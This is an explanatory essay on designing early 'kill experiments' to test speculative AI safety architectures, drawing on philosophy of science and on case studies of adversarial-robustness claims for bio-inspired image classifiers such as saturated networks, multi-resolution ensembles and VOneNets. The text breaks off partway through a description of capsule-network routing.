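# Early Kill Experiments for Speculative AI Safety Architectures

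## What a kill experiment is and what it can decide

A kill experiment is a small test that researchers run before the main investment in a project. They name in advance the result that would end or redirect the project.

Much AI safety work takes the standard designs as given and tries to train, monitor or restrict the systems that companies build from them. Kill experiments are useful for a different kind of safety research, in which researchers want to change the design itself. They argue that a different internal structure would make a system harder to fool, easier to inspect or less likely to deceive its users. These proposals are expensive to settle because a new design has to catch up with methods that engineers have refined for years before the two can be compared fairly, and by then most of the money has been spent. A kill experiment tests the proposal's load-bearing assumption early,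 meaning the claim without which the proposal has no advantage over ordinary methods.

The term "kill experiment" comes from drug discovery, where it is usually called a "killer experiment". Hait and Stoffels (2021), in *A primer for academic entrepreneurs on academic-industrial partnerships*, define it as an experiment designed to disprove the hypothesis underlying a project. Suppose a laboratory has a molecule that seems to block an enzyme in cancer cells. The killer experiment gives the molecule to cancer cells that lack the enzyme. If those cells die too, the molecule is killing them some other way, and the explanation of how it works is wrong. *Technology Readiness Level Roadmap for Developing Innovative Herbal Medicinal Products* adds that surviving a well-designed killer experiment is a compelling argument for continuing a project. Similar terms are used throughout the industry. *Torching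 the Haystack* (2013) models a "Quick-Kill" strategy for clearing weak drugs out of the pipeline, and in Bloomberg's *Big Pharma Grants License to Kill Drug Programs as Costs Surge*, AstraZeneca's research head talks about "good kills".

AI research has no established term for this kind of experiment. The closest general idea is "de-risking", which the essay *Research as a Stochastic Decision Process* describes as finding a low-effort way to become confident about whether a task is feasible before trying to complete it.

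### Terms from machine learning

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable numbers, its weights. It turns an input, such as the pixels of a photograph, into an output, such as the probability that the photograph shows a cat. Nobody writes the weights by hand. During training, a program runs the network on many examples, measures how wrong the outputs are with a single number, the loss, and adjusts the weights to make the loss smaller. The gradient supplies the direction. It records, for each weight, how fast the loss would rise if that weight increased slightly, so the program moves every weight a small step the other way:

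$$w \leftarrow w - \eta \,\nabla L(w)$$

Here $w$ stands for the weights, $L$ for the loss and $\eta$ for the step size. Engineers choose the step size and several other settings themselves, and tuning is the search for good values. Training also involves chance, for instance in the starting weights. A number called the seed fixes the random draws, and careful researchers repeat an experiment with several seeds.

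An attacker can use the gradient of a trained network's loss, with the weights fixed, to find which small changes to the input would raise the loss fastest. An adversarial example is an input chosen or altered to make the network get it wrong. For images, the alteration is often too slight for a person to notice. An attacker can also find adversarial examples without the gradient, by trial and error. *Can AI Detect Life?* (2026) reports such searches against a classifier that estimates whether a sequence can copy itself. Each search had 300 queries to find a sequence that the classifier would accept with high confidence, whether or not the sequence was a real replicator. Adversarial examples matter for safety because an attacker can make a network fail even if it scores very well on ordinary inputs.

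A baseline is the ordinary method that researchers compare a new one against. The comparison is fair only if both methods get equal resources and tuning. An ablation removes one component to see how much of the result depends on it. Some researchers use "ablation" more loosely, as in *Can AI Detect Life?*, which applies it to experiments that replaced the network with six other AI methods. A better term for replacing the credited component with an ordinary one, while leaving everything else unchanged, is "component swap."

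"Architecture" strictly means which parts a network has and how they connect. Here it also covers training schemes that shape a network's internal structure. A rule about which weights may learn from which data can divide a network into parts, much as its layout can, and it raises the same question of whether the division does any good.

### Kill rules

A kill experiment needs a kill rule, a written threshold at which the project stops. Researchers set it before they see the data, because otherwise a bad result would only start a debate about whether to stop.

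*TypedCSIP* (2026), which concerns a training method for classifying conflicts in Chinese legislation, has an unusually strict kill experiment. The plan fixes eighteen seeds for each configuration and allows no more. If the main result misses the threshold, the project gives up the whole line of work as a candidate for its primary contribution. It tests a second network only if the first one passes. The plan also sets rules for failed runs in advance, so nobody has to decide whether to count them after seeing the scores. If a machine runs out of memory, the same seed is rerun up to twice, and if training itself fails, a backup seed replaces it.

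*MMLA* (2026), a proposal for a memory architecture, has a table that pairs each possible observation with a conclusion and a required action. If the central effect does not appear, work stops before anyone trains the next component. If an audit finds leaked data or a faulty evaluator, the affected result is void and the idea remains untested. The table is most useful for separating a negative result from an invalid one. But the proposal's next experiment has not been run, so its rules have not yet forced anyone to give anything up. *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (2026) offers better evidence that researchers can be held to such rules, because it set "live/die" branches before every paid experiment and reports two unfavourable verdicts.

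### Demonstrations, benchmarks and full evaluations

Researchers build a demonstration to show that something can work. They pick the task, adjust the system until it succeeds and present the success. This is legitimate, and new ideas often need it, but no outcome of a demonstration would end the project, because a failure leads to more adjusting. *Perspectives on Machine Learning from Psychology's Reproducibility Crisis* (2021) describes a related habit, in which researchers try various ideas against a benchmark and publish only the most promising. It proposes stating falsifiable predictions before the experiment.

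A benchmark is a standard dataset with a scoring rule and a public ranking. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, set out what such a score measures. Take a model $f$, an evaluation set $D_e$ of inputs $x_i$ with correct answers $y_i$, and a rule $\ell$ that assigns a penalty to each error. The score is the average penalty:

$$\hat{R}(f) = \frac{1}{|D_e|}\sum_{(x_i,y_i)\in D_e} \ell(f(x_i), y_i)$$

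This average is a good estimate of the model's error on new data if the evaluation data are independent of the model, drawn independently from one fixed distribution, and numerous enough. Freiesleben and Zezulka allow that weaker versions of these conditions sometimes suffice. Any larger conclusion needs further assumptions, which they write as $M(F) \wedge A \rightarrow I$, meaning that the measurement and the assumptions together imply the inference. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, current methods reach about 99.87 per cent accuracy. That figure supports a conclusion about more digits from the same source, but very little about an attacker, who chooses inputs deliberately and so breaks the condition of independent draws. A kill experiment can use a benchmark, but someone first has to write down the assumption that connects the score to the safety claim.

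A full evaluation measures whatever a user would care about, at realistic scale, after the main investment. A kill experiment leaves most of that out, so an obvious objection is that a small one can't justify rejecting an idea. *The Agentic Researcher* (Zimmer, Pelleriti and colleagues, 2026) lets AI research agents use small runs to catch bugs, but forbids them from drawing conclusions from those runs or dropping an idea because it failed on a toy problem.

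The objection is sound for proposals whose benefit is expected only in large systems, but much weaker when the mechanism should also work in a small network. Someone who claims that a certain wiring pattern blocks adversarial examples needs to explain why it would start working only at a billion weights. The plan should state any such reason before the test, along with the scale at which the effect should appear.

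### What a failed test condemns

Scale is one instance of an old problem. The French physicist Pierre Duhem, in *Physical Theory and Experiment*, argued that an experiment in physics can never condemn a single hypothesis, only a whole group of them. To derive a prediction $O$ from a hypothesis $H$, a scientist also needs auxiliary assumptions $A_1, \dots, A_n$ about the instruments, the conditions and the rest of the theory:

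$$(H \wedge A_1 \wedge \dots \wedge A_n) \rightarrow O$$

If $O$ does not occur, at least one item in the bracket must be false, but logic alone cannot determine which. The philosopher W. V. O. Quine later extended this point from physics to all knowledge, and it is now called the Duhem–Quine problem.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* recounts how Newton's mechanics gave the wrong orbit for Uranus. Astronomers kept the mechanics, supposed that an unknown planet was pulling on Uranus, and so found Neptune in 1846. When Mercury's orbit also came out wrong, they postulated another planet, Vulcan. Vulcan did not exist, and the discrepancy remained until general relativity explained it. The two explanations had the same form, so astronomers could not tell from the form beforehand which would succeed.

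In machine learning, the auxiliary assumptions are mostly mundane. The implementation may be at fault. Zimmer and colleagues describe an agent that ran out of memory and concluded that its method did not scale. The cause was one large matrix that the program didn't need to store, and once the agent replaced it, the method ran and clearly beat the baseline. The tuning may also be at fault. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024) compares three standard training methods and finds that one of them, Adam, looks worse than the other two under one range of settings, but the gap disappears with a different range for Adam. Sometimes the measurement is at fault. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026), a study of predicting when a network will acquire an ability, lists ten failures and their causes in a "kill ledger". In one entry, a rule defined an event as reaching half of a maximum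 value. Outliers distorted it twice, so the researchers adopted an absolute criterion.

According to *Research as a Stochastic Decision Process*, someone who says "I tried X and it didn't work" has usually tried perhaps 0.1 per cent of the possible implementations of X. The essay recommends finding out why the attempt failed because, unlike the failure alone, the reason can rule out a whole family of attempts.

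If poor tuning could excuse every failed test, no proposal could ever be rejected. Laudan, in *Demystifying Underdetermination*, objects that a logically possible defense is not always a reasonable one. A defender can always blame the tuning, but this is no longer reasonable after a generous and equal search for good settings. Machine learning researchers can also isolate the parts of a system more easily than Duhem thought physicists could. He compared the physicist to a doctor, who must infer the seat of an illness from symptoms of the whole body, and not to a watchmaker, who can take a watch apart and examine each wheel. Researchers can remove or swap a component of a neural network, or run a positive control, which is a test on a case where they already know the right answer. The comparison with a watch is imperfect because the remaining parts adapt to each other when the network is retrained.

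A kill experiment can settle whether to keep funding an idea, but it cannot prove the idea false. Hait and Stoffels hold that a negative killer experiment in drug development does not doom a project, but adds to the time and money it needs, which could have gone to other candidates.

### Popper, Platt and Mayo on test design

Popper (1962), in *Conjectures and Refutations*, observed that confirmations of nearly any theory are easy to find if one looks for them. When he described a child's case to the psychologist Alfred Adler, Adler immediately explained it by his theory of inferiority feelings, though he had not seen the child. Einstein's theory, by contrast, predicted that the sun would bend starlight by a definite amount, and the eclipse observations of 1919 could have refuted it. Popper held that a confirmation counts only if the prediction was risky in this way, and that scientists must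 agree beforehand on which observations would refute the theory, which is the case for a kill rule. He also noted that a theory's admirers can always save it by adding an auxiliary assumption, but that each rescue lowers its scientific standing.

The biophysicist John Platt (1964), in *Strong Inference*, added the use of rival hypotheses. His procedure is to devise several hypotheses, find an experiment whose possible outcomes will each exclude at least one of them "as nearly as possible", run it cleanly, and repeat with whatever remains. He recommends asking what experiment could disprove a given theory, and what hypothesis a given experiment disproves. Duhem held that decisive experiments of this sort are impossible in physics, and Platt partly concedes this by writing "as nearly as possible". For a new architecture, the useful rival hypothesis is nearly always that the gain came from more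 computation, better tuning or an easier test, and that the proposed mechanism contributed nothing. If both explanations predict success on a test, even a very high score cannot show which is right.

The philosopher Deborah Mayo (2025) argues in *Severe Testing* that data support a hypothesis only if they agree with it and the hypothesis would very probably have done worse on the test if it were false. A defence that survives a weak attack meets only the first condition. Mayo applies the same standard to rejecting a claim, so a failure is good evidence against a proposal only if a working version would very probably have passed.

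### False kills and false passes

A kill experiment can make two errors. It can stop a proposal that would have worked (a false kill) or continue one that will not (a false pass). If $W$ means "the proposal works", the false kill rate is $P(\text{stop} \mid W)$ and the false pass rate is $P(\text{continue} \mid \neg W)$. For a test of fixed size, a stricter threshold lowers the false pass rate but raises the false kill rate. Whether the test is worth running depends on both rates, the resources it requires, and how promising the proposal looked beforehand.

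In most engineering, a false pass wastes money until users see the product fail. A worthless AI safeguard, however, may look fine for years, because the harm it should prevent can be rare, or can appear only under attack or in systems more capable than any available for testing. Meanwhile, developers who trust it may relax other precautions or release a system they would otherwise have held back, which can leave them worse off than if nobody had proposed it.

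False kills are harmful for a different reason. If a company drops a promising way to make models faster, its competitors have a strong commercial reason to try it again. A design whose main benefit is safety has fewer sponsors, and one well-known negative result may be enough to keep them away. Unconventional designs are also the most likely to fail from insufficient tuning, since the baseline has been tuned for years. Setting a very high or very low threshold therefore reduces one kind of error by increasing the other. A test that distinguishes a failed mechanism from a poor implementation can reduce both.

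Most of the evidence on how to build kill experiments comes from seven machine learning proposals, many of them modeled on the brain. The rest comes from drug development, where companies have measured the effects of stopping projects early. Each of the seven proposals has a documented claim and a documented test that bears on it. Some lost their supposed advantage under testing, and others kept at least part of it. Both kinds of result are needed because, if every proposal had failed, any harsh test would look like a good one. The seven are not a random sample. Researchers rarely write up ideas they abandon, so these cases can show how tests succeed or go wrong, but not how often new architectures fail.

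## Image classifiers modelled on biological vision and neurons

*Bio-inspired Robustness* (Machiraju, Choung and colleagues, 2021) shows a photograph of a dog beside a copy with slight noise added. A person can hardly tell the two apart, but a standard image classifier labels the copy as toilet paper. People rarely make such mistakes, so several groups have tried to find what in the eye or brain prevents them and build it into networks. Researchers have claimed robustness, meaning accuracy that holds up under attack, for networks with saturated neurons, networks that imitate eye movements, and capsule networks, whose neurons work in groups that each represent part of an object.

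These proposals depend on the borrowed biological feature leaving few adversarial examples for an attacker to find. The usual evidence is that an attack found few, which is inconclusive because a weak attack finds few on any network. Two of the proposals lost most of their reported robustness when other researchers used stronger attacks.

### Saturated neurons

A unit in an artificial network multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the results and passes the sum through a fixed curve, the activation function. One explanation of adversarial examples is that an attacker can shift hundreds of pixels slightly, each in the right direction, so that the small effects add up to a large change in the sum. *Biologically inspired protection of deep networks from adversarial attacks* (Nayebi and Ganguli, 2017) argued that real neurons avoid this. A neuron receives its inputs on branches called dendrites,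 which contain electrically active channels that behave like switches. These channels limit simple addition to roughly ten to a hundred inputs. Much of the dendrite also sits so far above or below its switching threshold that a small disturbance has no effect.

Nayebi and Ganguli did not simulate dendrites. They trained ordinary networks so that most units sat on a flat part of the activation function, a condition known as saturation. One common activation function, the sigmoid, is an S-shaped curve that flattens out near 0 and near 1. Another, the ReLU, outputs zero for any negative sum and the sum itself otherwise, so it is flat only below zero. To push the units onto the flat parts, they added a penalty to the loss:

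$$\lambda \sum_{l=1}^{D}\sum_{i=1}^{N_l}\phi_c(h_i^l)$$

Here $h_i^l$ is the summed input to unit $i$ of layer $l$, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty. The function $\phi_c$ measures how far the unit is from saturation. For the ReLU it is $\max(0,h)$. For the sigmoid $\sigma$ it is the slope of the curve, $\sigma(h)(1-\sigma(h))$, which shrinks towards zero at both ends. They raised $\lambda$ gradually during training and found this essential.

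They tested the networks on the MNIST digits with an attack called the fast gradient sign method. It takes the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels and moves every pixel by the same amount $\epsilon$ in whichever direction raises the loss:

$$x' = x + \epsilon \,\text{sign}(\nabla_x L)$$

They set $\epsilon$ to 0.25, with pixel values between 0 and 1. Their baselines were an ordinary network and one given adversarial training, which adds attacked images to the training data. The table gives their results as accuracy on clean images, then on attacked ones.

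| Network | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | Saturation penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid | 97.6% / 0% | 92.27% / 81.71% | 97.01% / 94.43% |
| ReLU | 98.1% / 0.41% | 92.29% / 91.04% | 95.24% / 94.59% |
| Convolutional | 99.35% / 5.62% | 99.32% / 83.83% | 99.33% / 98.45% |

The saturated networks outperformed adversarially trained networks in all three designs, even though they were not trained on attacked images. Nayebi and Ganguli also tried stronger attacks that adjust the image over many steps. In some cases they ran an attack for 30 million steps without making the saturated network produce the intended error, while fewer than ten steps were usually enough for the ordinary network.

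Within ten days, Brendel and Bethge (2017) offered another explanation in *Comment on Biologically inspired protection of deep networks from adversarial attacks*. They trained their own saturated networks and examined the gradients. In the sigmoid network, more than 98 per cent of the gradient's elements were exactly zero, and the rest were sixteen orders of magnitude smaller than in an ordinary network. The attack uses the sign of the gradient, so it does not change a pixel whose gradient is zero. For 97.9 per cent of the images, every element was zero, so the "attacked" image was identical to the original. Accuracy under attack was 96.6 per cent, close to the 97.2 per cent on clean images, because the test mostly measured clean accuracy again.

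The penalty makes this outcome likely. A network's gradient is a product that includes the slopes of its activation functions, and the sigmoid penalty is the sigmoid's slope. Training therefore shrinks the gradient the attack depends on, until the computer rounds it to zero.

To test whether the network was robust or the gradient calculation had failed, Brendel and Bethge made the sigmoids less steep while they computed the gradient. This barely changes the units' outputs but keeps the gradient large enough to compute. They then gave the resulting images to the original saturated network, and its accuracy on attacked images fell from 96.6 to 1.7 per cent. A similar correction took the ReLU network from 98.0 to 8.4 per cent. They also varied the steepness in stages and found that the attack's success closely followed the share of nonzero gradient elements, which is hard to explain if the network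 itself were robust.

Brendel and Bethge did not have the original code, so they tested a reimplementation and could not be certain that the original networks would fail in the same way. They concluded only that nobody had yet shown the robustness to be more than a numerical artefact. Their reimplementation did reproduce the original's clean accuracy, apparent robustness and general shape of the weights, so any hidden difference would have to be unusual. They did not test the convolutional network, which had the highest score.

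The 30 million steps do little to support the claim, because all the extra attacks also followed the gradient and so shared the weakness of the first. Nayebi and Ganguli report that the image kept changing during the long runs, so those gradients cannot all have been zero. But they used Adam, which rescales its steps and can keep changing an image even when the gradient is little more than rounding error.

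They had also explained the robustness geometrically. As they moved an input from one digit towards another, a saturated network's output stayed flat over long distances and then changed abruptly, and they took the flatness as protection. But the output can be perfectly flat at an input close to where it changes, and an attacker who follows the gradient will not find that change even if it is close.

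### Gradient masking and adaptive tests

Researchers call this failure gradient masking. The adversarial examples still exist, but the gradient no longer points towards them. Causes include saturation, random noise, which changes the gradient each time it is computed, and operations that have no useful gradient.

Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, explain why the mistake is so easy to make. A benchmark score is an average over fixed inputs, but robustness depends on the worst input near each of them:

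$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{x'\,:\,\mathcal{D}(x,x')<\epsilon} L(f(x'),y)\right]$$

Here $\mathcal{D}$ measures how far the altered input $x'$ is from the original $x$, and $\epsilon$ is the largest change allowed. Researchers usually can't compute the maximum in the formula exactly, so they use their best attack instead. The measured accuracy is therefore an upper limit on the true accuracy, and a better attack can only lower that limit. Random testing can't replace an attack, because a million random trials have less than a 0.1 per cent chance of revealing a failure that occurs once in a billion tries.

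Carlini and colleagues ask that every defence come with a threat model, which states what the attacker wants, knows and may do. They say that without one, a claim of robustness is either impossible to refute or trivially false. The threat model should assume that the attacker knows how the defence works, because designs rarely stay secret. Testing should therefore be adaptive, meaning that the tester studies the particular mechanism, works out what could defeat it, and builds the attack around that. Standard attacks with default settings are not enough, because their designers tuned them on older networks.

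They also give several quick checks for masking. A many-step attack should do better than a single-step one. Attacks should succeed more often as the permitted change grows, until they always succeed. Attacks that use the gradient should beat those that don't, and should certainly beat random noise. If any of these checks fails, the attack is probably at fault. Carlini and colleagues warn against treating the list as a pass-or-fail test of a defence, because a worthless defence can pass every check and some of the strongest defences do not.

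A year later Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, looked at whether such advice had worked. Almost no designers had tested their defences with adaptive attacks in 2017, about a third had in 2018, and nearly all did by 2020. Tramèr and colleagues still broke all thirteen defences they chose from leading conferences, and most of these added no robustness. They contacted the designers, and all but one group replied and agreed that the attacks worked.

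The original tests had often reused an attack adapted to an earlier defence instead of one designed for the new defence. Tramèr and colleagues needed no new techniques, and their attacks were simpler than the ones they replaced. But no single attack would have broken all thirteen defences, and they concluded that adaptive testing cannot be automated. A research manager therefore cannot rely on a ready-made attack for this kill experiment, and needs someone, preferably not the inventor, who understands the proposal well enough to attack it.

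### Testing the attack on a known case

An attack's failure to find an adversarial example is informative only if the attack would have found one had it existed. Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, check this with a positive control, which they call a unit test after the small automatic checks that programmers run on their code.

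The testers keep all of the defended network except its last layer. For each test image, they sample points very close to it and points at the edge of the permitted distance. They then train a new last layer to put the near points in one class and the edge points in another. If the new layer separates them perfectly, each edge point is a planted adversarial example. If it does not, they skip the image. They then run the designers' original attack on the modified network. They also try random guessing to check that the planted examples are not too easy to find.

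If an attack misses adversarial examples known to exist, its failure to find any in the original network is not evidence that there are none. The evaluations of eleven out of thirteen published defences failed this test. Other researchers had already broken nine of those eleven defences, and Zimmermann and colleagues broke the remaining two. A defence whose evaluation fails the test may still work, but its score is not yet evidence of robustness. The test takes far less work than a full attack, and every failure here correctly indicated a defence that could be broken.

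### Ensemble everything everywhere

*Ensemble everything everywhere* (Fort and Lakshminarayanan, 2024) draws on human vision. The eye always moves slightly and sees sharply only at the centre of its view, so the brain judges an object from a stream of shifted and blurred versions, whereas a standard classifier gets a single sharp image.

Their network therefore receives the same image at four resolutions, from 32 by 32 pixels down to 4 by 4, all enlarged to a common size and stacked. They add noise, small random shifts, and slight changes in contrast and colour to each version.

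The design also uses the network's intermediate layers. Fort and Lakshminarayanan attached a small classifier to each layer and found that an attack on the final output left most of the others unharmed. If an attacker altered a picture of a dog until the last layer classified it as a car, the middle layers still classified it as a dog. To use this, the network has to combine the layers' verdicts without letting one badly fooled layer decide. Their rule, CrossMax, takes a table of scores $Z_{ic}$, where layer $i$ scores class $c$, and adjusts it twice:

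$$Z'_{ic} = Z_{ic} - \max_{c'} Z_{ic'}, \qquad Z''_{ic} = Z'_{ic} - \max_{i'} Z'_{i'c}$$

The first subtraction prevents any one layer from dominating, and the second does the same for classes. The final score of a class is its third-highest value across the layers. The paper compares this to a Vickrey auction, in which the winner pays the second-highest bid, so a single extreme bid has less effect.

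They tested the network on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, sets of tiny colour photographs in 10 and 100 classes. The attacker could change each colour value by at most 8 steps out of 255, the usual limit for these images. Against AutoAttack, a standard set of automatic attacks, they reported about 72 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 48 per cent on CIFAR-100, without adversarial training. The best scores on the public leaderboard were then 73.71 and 42.67 per cent, both from adversarially trained networks.

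They also found that when they altered an image to make their network favour some class, the changes looked to a person like features of that class, whereas an ordinary network yields meaningless noise. Robust networks often have this property, so it suggested that the gradient was sound. They also ran ablations on CrossMax, using ten separately trained networks. Accuracy under a weaker attack was 22 per cent with both subtractions in the right order, and 4 per cent or less with either one missing or the order reversed.

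Zhang, Nikolić and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Masking All-at-Once*, applied the unit test to the original evaluation, and the attack found the planted example in only 60 per cent of cases. They also plotted the loss around an image and found many spikes, most of which disappeared when they switched off the random noise.

They next replaced CrossMax with a plain average of the layers' scores, and attacks became much more effective. Either CrossMax had made the network robust, or it had been hiding the gradient. To find out which, they made adversarial examples against the plain-average version and tried them on the original network. If CrossMax were protective, the original network should have resisted them, but the examples cut its accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 54 to about 33 per cent, well below its accuracy under direct attack.

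This also weakens the ablations as evidence, because an ablation can be no more reliable than the attack used to score it. Fort and Lakshminarayanan had measured each variant of CrossMax by how well it withstood a standard attack. If a component only hides adversarial examples from that attack, removing it makes accuracy collapse, just as removing a real protection would. The readable gradients were also weak evidence of robustness. Robust networks tend to have them, but Zhang and colleagues point out that networks that are not robust can have them too.

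An attack designed specifically for the defence cut accuracy from 62 to 11 per cent on CIFAR-10 and from 48 to 14 per cent on CIFAR-100. The starting figure for CIFAR-10 is lower than the reported 72 per cent because Zhang and colleagues used the code Fort and Lakshminarayanan released rather than the larger models behind the best published scores.

### The bug in the refutation

Those are corrected figures. Zhang and colleagues first reported 4 per cent on CIFAR-10 and 1 per cent on CIFAR-100, which would have meant that the design was almost worthless. Fort (2025) recounts in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* that he could not reproduce the result, and that he found out why when he examined their code in December 2024.

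The attack ran for up to twenty rounds. The program limited every change in each round to 8 steps out of 255, but it measured from the previous round's image instead of the original, so the total change allowed grew with every round. Fort measured changes of nearly 16 steps after two rounds and more than 30 after four. Twenty rounds allowed up to 160, at which point the noise could obscure the picture. Zhang and colleagues promptly acknowledged the mistake.

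The unit test is designed to catch attacks that are too weak, but this attack was too strong. An attack that exceeds its limit finds planted examples very easily, and only measuring the finished image shows that it exceeded the limit. In the corrected evaluation, Zhang and colleagues save the attacked images and then recheck them. This catches the error regardless of which line of code caused it, and lets an outsider verify the result without rerunning the attack.

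The correction made the failure smaller, but the original claim still did not hold. At this attack strength the accuracy of an ordinary network, or a simple average of ten, drops to about zero, so 11 and 14 per cent show some robustness. Fort argues that the true figure is higher, because his own attack, run within the proper limit against a stronger version of the network, left more than 20 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-100. He calls that result preliminary, and he invented the defence, so it is best read as an upper limit, as is every such measurement. Even at face value, it is less than half of the original 48 per cent.

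He also questions the measure of success, because some of the successful attacks seemed to change what a person would see. At a lecture he showed the audience two attacked images with a short list of possible labels, and most people agreed with the network that a house was a road and a sea was a mountain. If a change of 8 steps really turns one object into another, a network that follows the change has not made an error. The definition of an adversarial example assumes that small changes do not alter the true class, which may sometimes be false for very small photographs. But two images and a short list of labels cannot show how often this happens. A designer who wants a different measure should also propose it before the attack, because changing the measure after a failure is the kind of rescue that Popper warned about.

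### VOneNets and retinal fixations

Two other designs from biology came with smaller claims, and their inventors took masking into account when testing them. In 2020 Dapello, Marques and colleagues, in *Simulating a Primary Visual Cortex at the Front of CNNs Improves Robustness*, compared thirty networks with recordings from the primary visual cortex of monkeys, the first area of the cortex to process what the eye sees. The better a network predicted the neurons' responses, the better it withstood weak attacks, with a correlation of 0.85. They then built VOneNets, in which a fixed model of this brain area replaces the first layers of an ordinary network. The model has filters that respond to edges of various sizes and angles, two types of simulated cell, and random noise that grows with a unit's activity, as it does in real neurons.

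The table compares one VOneNet with the ordinary network it came from, ResNet50, and with an adversarially trained version of ResNet50. The images come from ImageNet, a collection of photographs in a thousand classes. "Corrupted" images have everyday faults such as blur.

| Network | Clean | Attacked | Corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.6% | 16.4% | 38.8% |
| Adversarially trained | 62.4% | 52.3% | 32.3% |
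| VOneNet | 71.7% | 51.1% | 40.0% |

The VOneNet nearly matches an adversarially trained network under attack and loses far less accuracy on clean images. But the attacks were very weak. In attacks that limit the change to each colour value, the limit ranged from a quarter of a step to one step on a 255-step scale. The adversarially trained network had been trained on changes of up to four steps, so the comparison left out the stronger attacks it was trained to resist.

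Dapello and colleagues averaged ten gradient samples at every step of the attack because the noise could have masked the gradient. In checks from Carlini and colleagues, accuracy fell steadily to zero as the permitted change grew, and attacks with more steps reduced accuracy further. When they kept the noise in training but turned it off during the attack, more than half of the gain remained, so the noise had done more than mask the gradient.

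Their ablations give less support to the biological explanation. Removing the noise lowered the VOneNet's accuracy under attack by 30.6 points, leaving it only about four points above the ordinary network. Adding noise to an ordinary network produced less than half of the total improvement, so the filters must contribute something in combination with the noise. But when Dapello and colleagues drew the filters' properties evenly from the biological range, without copying the proportions found in monkeys, robustness hardly changed. The versions with and without noise also predicted the monkey neurons' responses about equally well, though the version with noise was far more robust. Resemblance to the brain therefore cannot be the whole explanation, and Dapello and colleagues say the relationship is far from resolved.

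Reddy, Pant and colleagues (2020), in *Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Adversarial Robustness*, imitated the retina, which samples an image densely where the eye is pointing and sparsely elsewhere. Their network processes an image from five fixation points and averages the results. Averaging over several views might help by itself, so they compared their network with an ordinary one that also averaged over five regions of the image.

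Retinal fixations improved accuracy by up to about 30 points against changes of no more than 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, though in some tests the gain was close to zero. They made no significant difference against large changes. On CIFAR-10, the network did worse than an adversarially trained one, and its accuracy was near zero once the permitted change reached 0.05. On clean ImageNet photographs, it was 1.6 points more accurate than the best baseline.

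Reddy and colleagues also swapped the uneven sampling for evenly shrinking and re-enlarging the image, which loses detail as the retina does but without the dense centre. This made the network less robust than the baseline, so the robustness gain came from the uneven sampling. Their network also passed the usual checks for gradient masking: attacks with full access to it were more effective than attacks without, multi-step attacks were more effective than single-step ones, and an unlimited attack reduced accuracy to zero.

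The designers ran all these checks themselves, and Tramèr and colleagues showed that such checks often fall short. Most of the attacks on retinal fixations used only five steps. Reddy and colleagues found little change with twenty, but Zhang and colleagues used 500 in the first stage of their attack on the multi-resolution network. For both 2020 designs, the evidence supports claiming some protection against very small changes with little loss of ordinary accuracy, but not choosing them over adversarial training when a capable attacker is expected.

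Machiraju and colleagues reviewed designs of this kind and found that the evaluations were often inconclusive because every group tested differently. They ask designers to show that the biological component improves robustness and that it does so for the stated reason. If a filter is supposed to remove adversarial noise, for instance, the designers should check that the noise is gone. The reviewers add that a defence based on gradient masking has not brought a network closer to human vision, so it also fails as neuroscience.

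### Image robustness in 2025 and 2026

Zhang and colleagues recognise only three approaches that have held up, none of which copies the brain. Adversarial training is the most widely used. Certification computes a guaranteed minimum robustness for given images. Randomised smoothing classifies many noisy copies of an image, often a thousand, and derives a guarantee that holds with high probability. The multi-resolution network would have been a fourth approach, and would have taken little compute because it needed neither adversarial training nor repeated runs.

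Even against the best networks that Fort and Lakshminarayanan had to beat on the leaderboard in August 2024, an attacker could succeed on about a quarter of CIFAR-10 images and more than half of CIFAR-100 images, with changes that people mostly overlook.

Measurement is also still unreliable. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) reports that many assessments use mismatched models, unverified attack implementations and unequal amounts of computation. It introduces AttackBench, which runs the available implementations of gradient-based attacks under identical conditions and ranks them by how close they come to the best possible result. This should help testers avoid a faulty or weak version of a known attack. It cannot replace an adaptive test, because an attack that ranks first on familiar networks may still fail on a design that hides its gradient in a new way.

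The sensible starting assumption for a new design, then, is that its robustness is an artefact, and checking this takes little work compared with building the full system. Brendel and Bethge needed small networks and a count of zeros. Most of the work can be in obtaining a working version of the design. According to Carlini and colleagues, one team that examined a batch of defences in 2018 spent five times as long rebuilding them as attacking them. An inventor who releases working code and trained models removes most of that work, and also the excuse that critics tested something else.

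## Capsule networks

Capsule networks were designed to represent an object as an arrangement of parts, much as their inventors believed the human visual system does. Such a network should recognise objects from unfamiliar angles and be harder to fool with adversarial inputs. It should also be easier to inspect, since anyone could read off which parts it had assigned to which whole. All of these benefits depend on the assumption that the network assembles parts into wholes.

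Most image classifiers are convolutional networks, which slide the same small filters across a picture and record where each filter responds. Many then apply max pooling, which keeps the strongest response in each neighbourhood and discards its exact position. *Dynamic Routing Between Capsules* (Sabour, Frosst and Hinton, 2017) replaced max pooling with a step meant to keep track of how the parts of an object fit together.

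### Routing by agreement

A capsule is a group of neurons that outputs a vector. The vector's length, always below 1, represents the probability that a certain object or part is in the image. Its direction represents the pose, such as position, size and angle. If a digit tilts, its vector should turn without getting shorter.

Lower capsules detect parts and higher capsules detect wholes. Lower capsule $i$ multiplies its output $u_i$ by a learned matrix $W_{ij}$ to predict the output of higher capsule $j$. This prediction, $\hat{u}_{j|i} = W_{ij}u_i$, is its vote. Routing then decides, separately for every image, how much each vote counts. Every pair of capsules has a score $b_{ij}$ that starts at zero, and the program repeats four steps, usually three times:

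1. Turn the scores into coupling coefficients, which add up to 1 for each lower capsule: $c_{ij} = \exp(b_{ij}) / \sum_k \exp(b_{ik})$.
2. Add up the weighted votes for each higher capsule: $s_j = \sum_i c_{ij}\,\hat{u}_{j|i}$.
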